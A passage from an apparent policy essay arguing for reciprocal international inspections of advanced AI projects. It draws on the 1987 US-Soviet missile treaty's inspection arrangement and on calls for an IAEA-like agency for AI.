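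Reciprocity may be more persuasive, since the United States and China each want to know what the other is building. Rival powers have accepted reciprocal inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk, and the arrangement lasted 13 years.

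The inspectors at the Hercules plant only had to check whether banned missiles were leaving it, which they could do without learning how Hercules made its motors. Hercules also relied on military contracts, so the government could easily persuade it to cooperate. Counting chips or checking the size of a training run could work similarly. Testing what a model can do would reveal far more, and the two governments would be slower to accept it.

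The best long-term argument for joining may be that host states need protection too. The United States and China both have reason to fear a third country's agents breaking into their hospitals, or a small group using a stolen model to make a weapon. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need an agency like the IAEA with the power to inspect them.

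The United States and China might begin, as the nuclear powers did, by supporting inspections only in other countries. Those countries would resent the double standard, and the developers that matter most would escape inspection. But the agency could use that period to train examiners and show that it could keep secrets.
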